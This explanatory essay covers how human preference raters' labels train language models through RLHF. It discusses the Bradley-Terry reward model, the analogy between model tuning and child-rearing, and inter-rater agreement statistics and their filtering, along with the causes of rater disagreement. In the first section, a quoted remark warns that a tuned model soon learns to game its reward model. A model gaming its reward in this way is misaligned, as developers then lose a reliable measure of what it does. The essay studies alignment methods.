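# Disagreement among human preference raters compared with the consistency of caregivers

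## How raters' choices train a model, and how that is compared with raising a child

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies that build these models tune them partly on the judgments of raters, people who compare or score the models' outputs, usually for pay. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters often disagree, and a rater who sees the same two answers twice will sometimes choose differently the second time. Several writers have compared tuning a model to raising a child, and most people believe that inconsistent parents harm children. This raises the worry that a model "brought up" by many strangers who contradict one another will end up with muddled values. Whether the worry is justified depends on facts about raters and children, and on how training uses the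 raters' choices.

### From a choice to a score

After its first training on large amounts of text, a model doesn't reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with digressions about an internet gambling act and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been tuned with RLHF and other methods, answered in two plain sentences. Developers therefore begin by training the model on examples of questions with good answers. RLHF itself then has three steps.

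First, raters compare responses. Suppose a user writes, in a prompt taken from Lambert, that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply bluntly tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other sympathises and suggests one quick practice run, then rest. Neither reply is wrong, which is typical of the responses raters compare. "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer," according to the RLHF Book lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. The rater picks one, and the recorded choice is a preference label. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had about 40 contractors do this work. To save time, they asked each rater to rank between four and nine responses at once. Ranking four responses produces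 six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36.

Second, developers fit a reward model to the labels. This is usually another language model, altered to output a single number for a prompt and response. Developers use it because human judgment is costly and slow, and the tuning needs far more judgments than raters could supply. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, adds that raters are asked which of two outputs is better because human ratings are inconsistent. One rater may give a response six out of ten and another may give it four, yet both may prefer it to the same alternative.

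Choices between pairs don't come with numbers attached, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the sympathetic reply scores 2 and the blunt one scores 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the model predicts that raters will choose the sympathetic reply about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Lambert derives the formula from an older form in which each item has a positive strength and A beats B with probability p_A/(p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, then dividing top and bottom by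 exp(r_A), gives the formula above.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the rater's choice. If the sympathetic reply scores 2 and the blunt reply scores 1, a label for the sympathetic reply adds about 0.31 to the total penalty, and a label for the blunt reply adds about 1.31. Fitting a label for the blunt reply moves the two scores closer together. If 73 of 100 raters chose the sympathetic reply, fitting that pair alone would put the scores about 1 apart, a smaller gap than if the raters had all agreed.

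Third, developers tune the language model towards high scores. It writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. Raters do not need to see any of these responses. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), calls the reward model "just a vibe check" for what raters "statistically seem to like", and warns that a model soon learns to game it. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the tuned model's output diverges from the starting model's.

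Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the labels directly, along with any contradictions they contain. RLHF and related methods are also only one stage of tuning today. Lambert lists them alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Language models also now do part of the comparing that raters used to do. An argument about contradictory raters therefore concerns only one of several influences on a model.

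### Tuning as upbringing

Alan Turing compared training a machine to raising a child in 1950. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) retells the comparison and objects that Turing reduced education to rewards and punishments. It recommends a gentler model of parenting, in which developers start with firm alignment and loosen it as the system matures, much as parents give a growing child more room. Alignment would then correspond to the socialisation children get from family and school.

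*Parenting* (2019), which describes a training algorithm of that name, comes closer to the details of RLHF. It compares a person blocking an agent's dangerous action to a parent saying "no" to a toddler, and a person giving feedback on clips of the agent's past behaviour to a parent talking things over with an older child after the event. The paper calls these analogies loose. Aaron Scher's 2022 forum post *analogy of ai alignment as raising a child* compares alignment to the efforts of religious parents who try very hard to pass on their faith and sometimes fail because the child has goals of its own.

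RLHF does not fit some versions of the comparison well. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) criticizes developers for training a raw model first and adding values only afterwards, and proposes redesigning the training text to instil values from the start. On that view, raters become involved rather late to be compared to parents. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026), by contrast, uses caregivers' responses in place of raters' choices. It fits reward models to the ways adults responded to children in recorded conversations, then uses the reward models' scores to tune small language models. The aim is to teach grammar, though, and a child's grammar may depend on feedback quite differently from a child's values.

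### Four kinds of inconsistency

Talk of "inconsistent feedback" runs together several things that may have different effects.

Raters can disagree with each other, and so can caregivers. One rater likes the sympathetic reply to the nervous speaker, and another finds it patronising and picks the blunt one. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with each other a little under three-quarters of the time. Similarly, a grandmother might let a boy eat in front of the television when his father doesn't. Each adult may be perfectly predictable, and the boy may soon know which rule goes with which.

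One person's choices can also change over time. A rater who chose the sympathetic reply in March may choose the blunt one in April when shown the same pair. Similarly, a mother may laugh at a swear word on Saturday and punish the same word on Tuesday, when she is tired. Here the child can't learn a separate set of rules for each person, though he might learn to read her mood.

Raters can follow their instructions faithfully and still contradict the labels they gave last year if the developer has changed what counts as better. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling for training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Those later judgments were used to measure the models, not to train them, but a developer that gathered a second batch of training labels under the new priorities would have conflicting labels in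 its training data. Parents create the same kind of conflict when they let a child sleep in their bed for two years, then read a book on the subject and forbid it.

Finally, feedback can conflict within a single episode. A rater who compares three replies two at a time may prefer the sympathetic one to the blunt one, the blunt one to a joke, and the joke to the sympathetic one. No three scores can represent these preferences, because the sympathetic reply would have to score higher than itself. Having the rater rank all three together prevents this cycle, but the rater may still reward brevity in one reply and penalize it in another. For caregivers, the familiar example is the empty threat, as when a caregiver says "throw sand once more and we're going home" but stays after the child throws it again.

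### The argument and its rival

The worry can now take the form of an argument with three premises:

1. The preference labels used to train a model contradict one another.
2. Contradictory feedback makes children's values less coherent.
3. Training on preference labels resembles upbringing in the respects that make premise 2 true.

Conclusion: models trained this way will have incoherent values.

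An agent's values are coherent to the degree that its preferences survive rewording, contain no cycles, treat like cases alike and match its actions.

Premise 1 is hard to check by counting contradictory labels. Ouyang and colleagues report that, because of cost, most of their comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. Opposite labels on the same pair will therefore be rare in the training data, even if raters would often have disagreed about it. The contradictions are mostly between labels on similar pairs. For example, one rater rewards sympathy towards a nervous speaker, and another penalises it towards a nervous job applicant. Whether those two labels contradict each other depends on how alike the cases are.

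Premise 2 is about values, so it is narrower than the common belief that inconsistency is bad for children. A child who hits and shouts more than others may still have quite orderly views about what is fair. Evidence that inconsistent discipline leads to bad behaviour therefore supports the premise only if the behaviour reflects disordered values.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Tuning has to resemble upbringing specifically in whatever makes inconsistency harmful. If a child is harmed because she can't predict the people she depends on, a model would need something that functions like dependence. If she is harmed by learning that rules give way under pressure, the model would need to have applied such pressure and had the rules give way. One obvious difference is that a child can tell her father from her grandmother, whereas a standard reward model receives a prompt and a response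 but no information about who judged them. Another is that the model being tuned in the third step never receives an individual verdict, only a score fitted to many of them. It is also disputable whether a parent's approval works as a reward signal for a child or is just another event in her surroundings, to which her own brain attaches a value.

If premise 2 or 3 is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true for other reasons. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) makes a related criticism without mentioning children. It objects that common methods treat a pair on which raters split exactly like a pair on which they all agreed, and claims that models therefore overfit to inconsistent labels and learn "unjustified confidence" from ambiguous data. This claim is about the mathematics of training and needs only premise 1 from the list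 above.

The rival argument starts from the same disagreement and draws the opposite moral:

1. For most comparisons there is a better response, and each rater is more likely than not to pick it.
2. Raters' mistakes are random error: they fall equally in every direction, and one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.
3. A reward model pools the labels of many more people than bring up any one child.

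Conclusion: the pooled standard is steadier than any parent's.

The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied voting. If raters each pick the better response 70% of the time, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of nine about 90%, because their errors partly cancel. A lone parent who is right 70% of the time has no one else's judgments to offset the mistakes. Lambert expresses a similar hope when he writes that developers collect labels across many prompts, responses and raters to capture "a robust signal" of what is better. When only one rater labels each pair, there is no majority vote, so errors have to cancel inside the reward model as it fits one set of scores to many similar cases.

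By the same arithmetic, pooling raters' choices can make a shared mistake more likely. If each rater picks the better response only 40% of the time, perhaps because long answers impress them all, a majority of nine picks it about 27% of the time. The raters' error is systematic, so adding more raters of the same sort won't remove it.

Whether raters' errors cancel out also depends on whether a right answer exists. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) argues that raters' judgments can play three roles, which developers seldom distinguish. First, raters may be extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case a dissenting label is simply noise. Second, they may be providing evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether a statement is true, Condorcet's reasoning may justify going with the majority. If it concerns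 what a community finds offensive, the spread of opinion is what needs to be measured, and averaging would lose it. Third, raters may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how a system should behave, in which case there is no independent standard for judging their votes right or wrong.

So the rival's first premise fits designers' wishes and matters of fact much better than it fits the case of the nervous speaker, who might reasonably want either reply. Ouyang and colleagues write that aligning a model to the average preference may not be desirable where raters disagree, and that developers may want to give more weight to raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group.

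## How often raters agree with one another

The most direct way to measure agreement between raters is to give two of them the same pairs of responses and count how often they choose the same one. The result is called raw agreement, or inter-rater agreement. If two raters pick the same response in 73 of 100 pairs, their raw agreement is 73%. Several well-known projects have reported figures close to that. Two people flipping coins would agree on about 50 of the 100 pairs, so 73% is a weaker consensus than it may sound.

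### Correcting for chance

Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for the coin-flippers. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that could have been achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each choose the first and second response equally often, by chance they would both pick the first a quarter of the time and both pick the second a quarter of the time, so chance agreement is 0.5. With 73% raw agreement, kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.46, which means the raters' agreement is a little less than halfway between chance and perfect.

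Chance agreement depends on how often raters use each option. If two raters each mark 90% of responses safe and the rest unsafe, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Raw agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.44, slightly below the value for the raters who agreed 73% of the time. For choices between two responses in arbitrary order, 50% is usually a fair estimate of chance agreement.

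When raters give scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. In the common quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a disagreement of four points counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one. Raters who never give the same score can therefore have a high weighted kappa. Suppose one rater spreads scores evenly over 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another always scores the same response exactly one point higher. Their raw agreement is zero and their ordinary kappa is negative, but their quadratic weighted kappa is about 0.71. They rank the responses identically, which may be what the developer cares about. But a weighted kappa of 0.71 for one pair of raters and an ordinary kappa of 0.46 for another would not show that the first pair agreed more often.

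### The early figures

Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters whose labels trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. They also hired a second team from the same vendors to check whether the tuned models pleased people who had no part in the training. Those raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Only the first team had taken a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs, so such screening evidently doesn't guarantee higher agreement. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project on summarizing text, in which the researchers themselves agreed 73% of the time. Those researchers knew the task intimately, so careless contractors are probably not the only source of disagreement.

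In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. They took unusual care to make comparisons between answers unambiguous, giving raters a detailed procedure that included judging how trustworthy each answer's references were and marking how well the evidence supported each claim. A comparison took about ten minutes on average. Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, and researchers agreed with raters 74% of the time.

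*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a lower figure for Anthropic's first large dataset. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. They had mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and had checked the quality of the raters' writing instead of their labels, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lighter checking. The figure doesn't show how often the raters agreed with one another. It also rests on only about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspect were a poor sample, because their reward model predicted raters' choices several points less accurately on them than on the full test set.

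*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports results that at first seem more encouraging. The team at Peking University worked through a data company with about 70 raters, who labeled responses to provocative and harmful questions. The researchers inspected at least a tenth of each batch and accepted it only if the labels matched their own standards at least 90% of the time. For two weeks they rejected every batch. Over two months, agreement in these checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The researchers credit much of the improvement to a change in the task. Instead of asking for one overall judgment of harm, they had raters first go through 14 specific categories, such as privacy violation and animal abuse.

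Those checks measured whether raters had learned to apply the researchers' standards. When Ji and colleagues compared raters with each other, the raters agreed about 82% of the time on whether a response was safe, but only 62% of the time on which of two responses was more helpful and 61% on which was more harmless. Raters marked about 45% of responses safe, so chance agreement on safety is close to 50% and kappa is about 0.63. If chance agreement on the two comparisons is also 50%, their kappas are about 0.25 and 0.22. Raters can therefore learn to apply a rulebook very well and still often disagree about which of two answers is better.

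### What filtering does

Reported agreement is much higher in newer datasets. Some of the improvement is probably real, but much of it comes from developers removing disagreements before they measure agreement.

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) give an unusually open account of rater agreement in a dataset they built for the chip company NVIDIA. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. In the initial collection, the weighted kappa for helpfulness, a measure of agreement, was 0.465. The team and its contractor then clarified the instructions for awkward cases, used up to five raters per response, and kept only the scores of the three who agreed most. They also reviewed every label at least twice and discarded the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706. Finally, they dropped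 the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining raters were more than two points apart, and kappa reached 0.791. In total, they discarded about half of the labels collected.

NVIDIA both clarified its instructions and deleted the labels of people who disagreed, so nobody can tell from the three kappas how much each change contributed to the rise. Clearer instructions can make people agree more, but deleting labels this way raises kappa whether or not anyone's judgment has improved. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the differences reflected subjectivity or individual preference rather than misunderstanding, which is one reason they set the cutoff at two points and not lower. Other researchers studying the causes of disagreement calculated a kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for another dataset, MultiPref.

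The company's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was larger and more varied. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions compared responses to over 40,000 prompts, including coding and science questions and prompts in 13 languages other than English. The weighted kappa was 0.890 overall and lowest, at 0.857, for the multilingual part. Both values are above 0.8, which Wang and colleagues treat as strong reliability. They attribute the high agreement to strict recruitment and quality control, and to their filtering.

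Raters chose a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero for a tie. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team kept the three labels closest to each other. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2. Two of them prefer the second response, but the three labels kept are −2, −2 and −1, which all favor the first.

The team also excluded a pair if the three surviving labels were more than two points apart. With five raters, that rule can never exclude anything, because at least three must favour the same response, and labels that favour the same response are never more than two points apart. Even five labels chosen at random would pass. The kappa of 0.890 therefore measures agreement among the labels kept for training, not how often two raters picked at random from the 6,400 would have agreed.

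This filtering gives the reward model cleaner data if the outlying labels are mistakes, but if they are the honest preferences of a minority, it removes those preferences from the training data.

### What counting ties does

The treatment of ties can change an agreement figure just as much. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two language technology researchers rank research proposals written by AI systems on five criteria, with ties allowed. The rankings were used to test the systems, not as training labels, but the judgments are similar to those raters make. The rankings gave 150 comparisons that both researchers had judged. The two gave the same verdict in 44% of them, one called a tie where the other had a preference in 46%, and they preferred opposite proposals in 10%. They therefore agreed 44% of the time if a tie against a preference counts as disagreement,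 and 90% if it doesn't.

Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one rater called a tie and the other had a preference. By that rule, these two researchers agreed 67% of the time (44% plus half of 46%). Discarding every comparison in which either researcher called a tie would give at most 81%, because the 44% includes comparisons that both called ties. Agreement on the same 150 comparisons therefore ranges from 44% to 90% across four defensible rules.

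Most of the exact disagreement arose because one of the two researchers called ties more often, in 30% to 83% of comparisons depending on the criterion, while the other did so in at most 17%. On clarity, they gave the same verdict only 20% of the time but never preferred opposite proposals. The estimates are rough because there were so few comparisons (the 95% interval for exact agreement runs from 30% to 58%), but the effect of the counting rule is too large to be due to chance.

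Even specialists differ in this way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 researchers of Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, to compare pairs of paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Some of these experts never called a tie, while one did so in about a quarter of the comparisons. All five experts on a panel gave the same verdict 42% of the time, and at least four did so 66% of the time. Kappa, in a version for more than two judges, was 0.373. This is well below the 0.46 that corresponds to 73% agreement on a two-way choice, even though the experts had written criteria. The researchers excluded none of them for disagreeing. Paintings differ from chatbot responses, however, and judgments of artistic quality may be more personal than most.

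Anthropic avoided the problem by leaving ties out. Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the rater had expressed more than the weakest available preference. This should raise agreement, since people are most likely to differ on close calls, but the 63% is still lower than the InstructGPT and WebGPT figures.

### Harder questions and different comparisons

Two datasets with the same rules for ties and filtering may still differ in agreement because one contains harder choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two responses have scores 3 apart, each rater picks the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time, and two raters agree on about 91% of such pairs. If the scores are 1 apart, as they were for the sympathetic and blunt replies to the nervous speaker, agreement falls to about 61%. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. A developer who pairs good responses with terrible ones will therefore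 see high agreement but learn little from the ratings.

Agreement could decline as models improve, because two good responses may differ less. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted raters' choices less accurately when it gave both responses high scores. They offer several explanations, including that good responses are harder to tell apart and that the training data contained few very good ones. Raters in 2026 might therefore agree less than raters in 2022 even if they are just as good at the job.

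Agreement depends on the question raters are asked as well as on the responses they rate. Ji and colleagues' raters agreed much more on whether a response was safe than on which response was more helpful. In HelpSteer2, the initial weighted kappa was 0.465 for helpfulness but only 0.169 for coherence. The coherence figure is probably low largely because kappa discounts agreement expected by chance. Nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4 in the finished dataset, and when almost everyone gives high scores, most of the agreement is expected by chance.

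The multilingual part of HelpSteer3 may have had the lowest kappa because its raters, who were supplied by a different company, more often gave cautious verdicts near the middle of the scale. Weighted kappa compares the differences between raters' labels with the differences expected by chance. When labels cluster in the middle, the differences expected by chance shrink, so kappa can fall even if raters' labels are no further apart.

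Finally, the figures don't all compare the same people. Nakano and colleagues got nearly the same result whether they compared raters with each other or with researchers, but the two comparisons can also differ widely. In BeaverTails, raters came to match the research team's standards about 90% of the time in quality checks, but matched each other only 61% or 62% of the time on preferences. Anthropic's raters may have disagreed with each other more than InstructGPT's did, but the reported 63% and 73% don't establish this, because they measure different kinds of agreement on different text.

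No single number represents how much raters agree. Studies that compare raters with one another on which response is better, without heavy filtering, typically find agreement of about 60% to 77%. Contradictory judgments are therefore common, but these figures don't show whether the contradictions do any harm.

### From agreement to accuracy

The optimistic reading is that raters are individually unreliable and collectively excellent. To see what 73% agreement would mean on that reading, suppose that every pair has a better response, that each rater picks it with the same probability p, and that one rater's mistakes are independent of another's. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If a stands for their agreement,

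a = p² + (1 − p)²

Rearranging gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. With a at 0.73, p is about 0.84, so each rater is right about 84% of the time. This is higher than the 73% agreement rate because two raters disagree whenever just one of them is wrong. A majority of three such raters would be right about 93% of the time, and a majority of five about 97%. The 62% agreement on helpfulness in BeaverTails would mean that each rater was right about 75% of the time and a majority of five about 90%.

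If this is correct, Condorcet's argument works very well. But there are reasons to be careful with it.

Raters who agree 73% of the time could each be right 84% of the time, or only 16% of the time if something misleads them all in the same direction. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong.

A pair with only one label gets no majority vote, and pooling labels inside the reward model may work less well than a vote would. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. On the same assumptions as before, and if the reward model's mistakes are also independent of the raters', a reward model that accurate picks the better response about 79% of the time. That is slightly less often than a single rater does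 and far less often than a majority of five. The reward models were small by today's standards, and larger ones might do better.

The most serious difficulty is that different situations can produce the same 73% agreement. Suppose raters all agree on 46% of pairs, where one response is plainly better, and in effect choose at random on the other 54%. They will agree on 46% plus half of 54%, which is again 73%. In this case extra raters don't help, because one rater is enough for the easy pairs and the majority choice of five raters is still random on the rest.

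Suppose instead that no rater makes mistakes, and that on every pair 84% of raters sincerely prefer one response and 16% sincerely prefer the other. By the same equation, two raters picked at random will agree 73% of the time. A majority of five will side with the larger group about 97% of the time, but here it overrules a minority rather than correcting errors. Whether that is desirable depends on what raters are for.

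Showing raters the same pair twice can help to distinguish random error from stable differences in taste. If all disagreement is independent random error, raters should repeat their earlier choice only about as often as a colleague would make it, but if they have stable tastes, they should repeat it more often. Zhao and colleagues showed each of their painting experts 30 pairs a second time, and the experts repeated their verdicts between 78% and 93% of the time. Their report of how often four or five experts agreed implies that two experts on the same panel agreed only 63% to 70% of the time. Memory may have helped the experts repeat their verdicts, since as few as ten other pairs separated the two showings, but the gap suggests that they differed in taste or standards as well as making slips. The study doesn't show whether the same is true of people who compare chatbot responses.

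## What lies behind a disagreement: error, ambiguity, taste or no settled opinion

When two raters choose different responses, the dataset records their opposite labels but not the reasons for them. One rater may have misread a response. The two may have understood the question differently, or wanted different things from the answer. Or neither may have had an opinion until they were asked to choose. Collecting more labels helps with only some of these causes, so it matters which are common.

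### Five sources of disagreement

Raters sometimes make mistakes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a case from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the replies. A user asked when the world would end, and the chatbot only repeated the question. The same rater scored this non-answer 1 out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on another. The 47 looks like random error by someone who wasn't reading closely.

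Other prompts have more than one reasonable reading. If a user asks when Malaysia became independent, the answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that two answers can both be valid.

Raters who read a prompt the same way can still differ in taste. For example, some people like thorough answers and others don't. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites two responses to the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One works through a list of factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person.

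Another of their prompts asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response objects that physical discipline is never acceptable, and the other starts to list methods. Raters who disagree here probably differ in their values, either about how people may treat animals or about whether a model should correct the person who asked.

A rater may also have no settled opinion. One person in PRISM scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100, which are hard to reconcile with a single opinion of the reply.

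These causes can be hard to tell apart. A rater who prefers the sympathetic reply to the nervous speaker may have a taste for warmth, or may take "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive while a colleague takes it to mean practical. Clearer instructions could settle a disagreement about what the word means, but not a difference in taste. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that showing raters the same pair again won't distinguish the two, because someone who always reads "helpful" the same way will answer consistently.

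### Reading the disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had published only pooled results. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, each labeled by four raters. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, counting those that NVIDIA dropped for high disagreement. Its three to five raters per pair scored each response separately, so the researchers treated the higher-scoring response as the preferred one.

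A pair counted as disputed if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater had called a tie or expressed only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. A single dissenter among four raters is enough to make a pair disputed, so these figures aren't comparable with the rate at which two raters disagree. Raters strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

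The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. One pair could have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
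| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One style of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. They estimate that more than 75% of disagreements are influenced by factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt.

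The percentages are rough. The team developed its categories on 100 disputed pairs from each dataset, and three authors then classified 50 more from each to check how well they agreed. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, so they did not always agree on the causes. With a sample of 100, a reported 20% is compatible with a true share of about 13% to 29%.

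A bigger problem is that no row of the table covers a rater who skimmed a response or clicked the wrong button, and reading the pair afterwards can't reveal this. The last row covers mistakes made by the models, such as false statements that one rater notices and another misses. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so someone looking for a sensible reason to disagree will usually find one. Classifying undisputed pairs in the same way would have shown whether these differences are more common where raters disagree, but the classification covered only disputed pairs. It therefore shows only that most disagreements could be reasonable.

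Some separate evidence suggests that taste matters. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports. Agreement (kappa) was about 0.50 for reports on law and 0.48 for science, but only 0.35 for the arts and 0.37 for daily life. Carelessness alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, though the paired law reports may also have differed more in quality.

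The causes of disagreement also depend on the prompts. Disagreements over safety and refusal style were common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, many of which a model is likely to refuse.

Raters can disagree even when they would have been happy with either response. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses separately, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of 107 prompts, a majority accepted two or more responses. If forced to choose between two responses they both accepted, some participants would have given opposite labels. Chua and colleagues interpret the 79% as evidence of several coherent local viewpoints, but it is weaker evidence for that. Participants accepted about 65% of all responses, and people accepting at random at that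 rate would produce about 80%.

### Asking the same person again

The painting experts in Zhao and colleagues' study mostly repeated their earlier judgments. People who compare chatbot responses may be less consistent, though the evidence is limited.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants to compare two replies to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT, one that drew on stored facts about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of them (68%). They chose the same reply again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better" (34 of 46), and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better" (17 of 29). The researchers then tested their reward models only on the strong preferences.

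A 68% match is surprisingly low given that participants were judging answers to their own questions and that a program had chosen pairs that differed substantially. But participants could also rate the responses as about the same, so some mismatches may come from people who changed their answer to a tie rather than reversing their preference. The sample is also small, and even if the 75 comparisons are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 77%.

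Leaving ties aside, a 68% match between one rater's repeated judgments is as hard to interpret as 73% agreement between different raters. It could come from someone who has a definite preference on every pair and expresses it correctly 80% of the time, or from someone who has a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and flips a coin on the rest. Enough repetitions would reveal the first person's preference on every pair, but the second person has no preference to find on most of them.

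Changing the format of the question also changes people's answers. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. Each rater scored responses one at a time and, on a separate occasion, compared the same responses in pairs. The two methods led to the same verdict only 60% of the time, or 88% if a tie counts as matching any verdict. Two raters who both compared in pairs gave the same verdict 59% of the time, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the rater.

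Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not in the other, and inferred that few pairs are inherently ambiguous. That inference may be too strong, because only two people judged each pair, and two people can easily agree by chance on an ambiguous pair or disagree on a clear one.

Results from other tasks vary widely. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people rescored images after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.79 with their old ones, compared with about 0.67 between different people. Much of the apparent disagreement between people was therefore inconsistency within each person, but some was a lasting difference between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. Their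 ratings never changed by more than one point when they saw a pair again in reverse order, even though they agreed only modestly with one another.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rescored 250 texts for how subjective they were. Their second scores agreed more with each other than with their own first scores, probably because their understanding of the task had changed in the same direction. This kind of disagreement comes from the instructions and can disappear without anyone's taste changing.

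### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers had run into this problem by 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the correlation was so low that the answers looked close to random. Converse concluded that many respondents had no stable attitude on these issues. They answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues recount later work which found that non-attitudes don't predict what people do or fit with their other opinions, and that offering "I don't know" as an option changes survey results dramatically.

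The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. This explains why someone may choose A over B and then give B the higher score when rating each on a numerical scale. It also explains why people choose differently when the same facts are described as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

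*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports a similar reversal with chatbot responses. For one prompt, raters who compared two responses side by side preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but the other scored higher when each response was rated separately. The researchers attribute such conflicts to raters systematically valuing different things in different formats.

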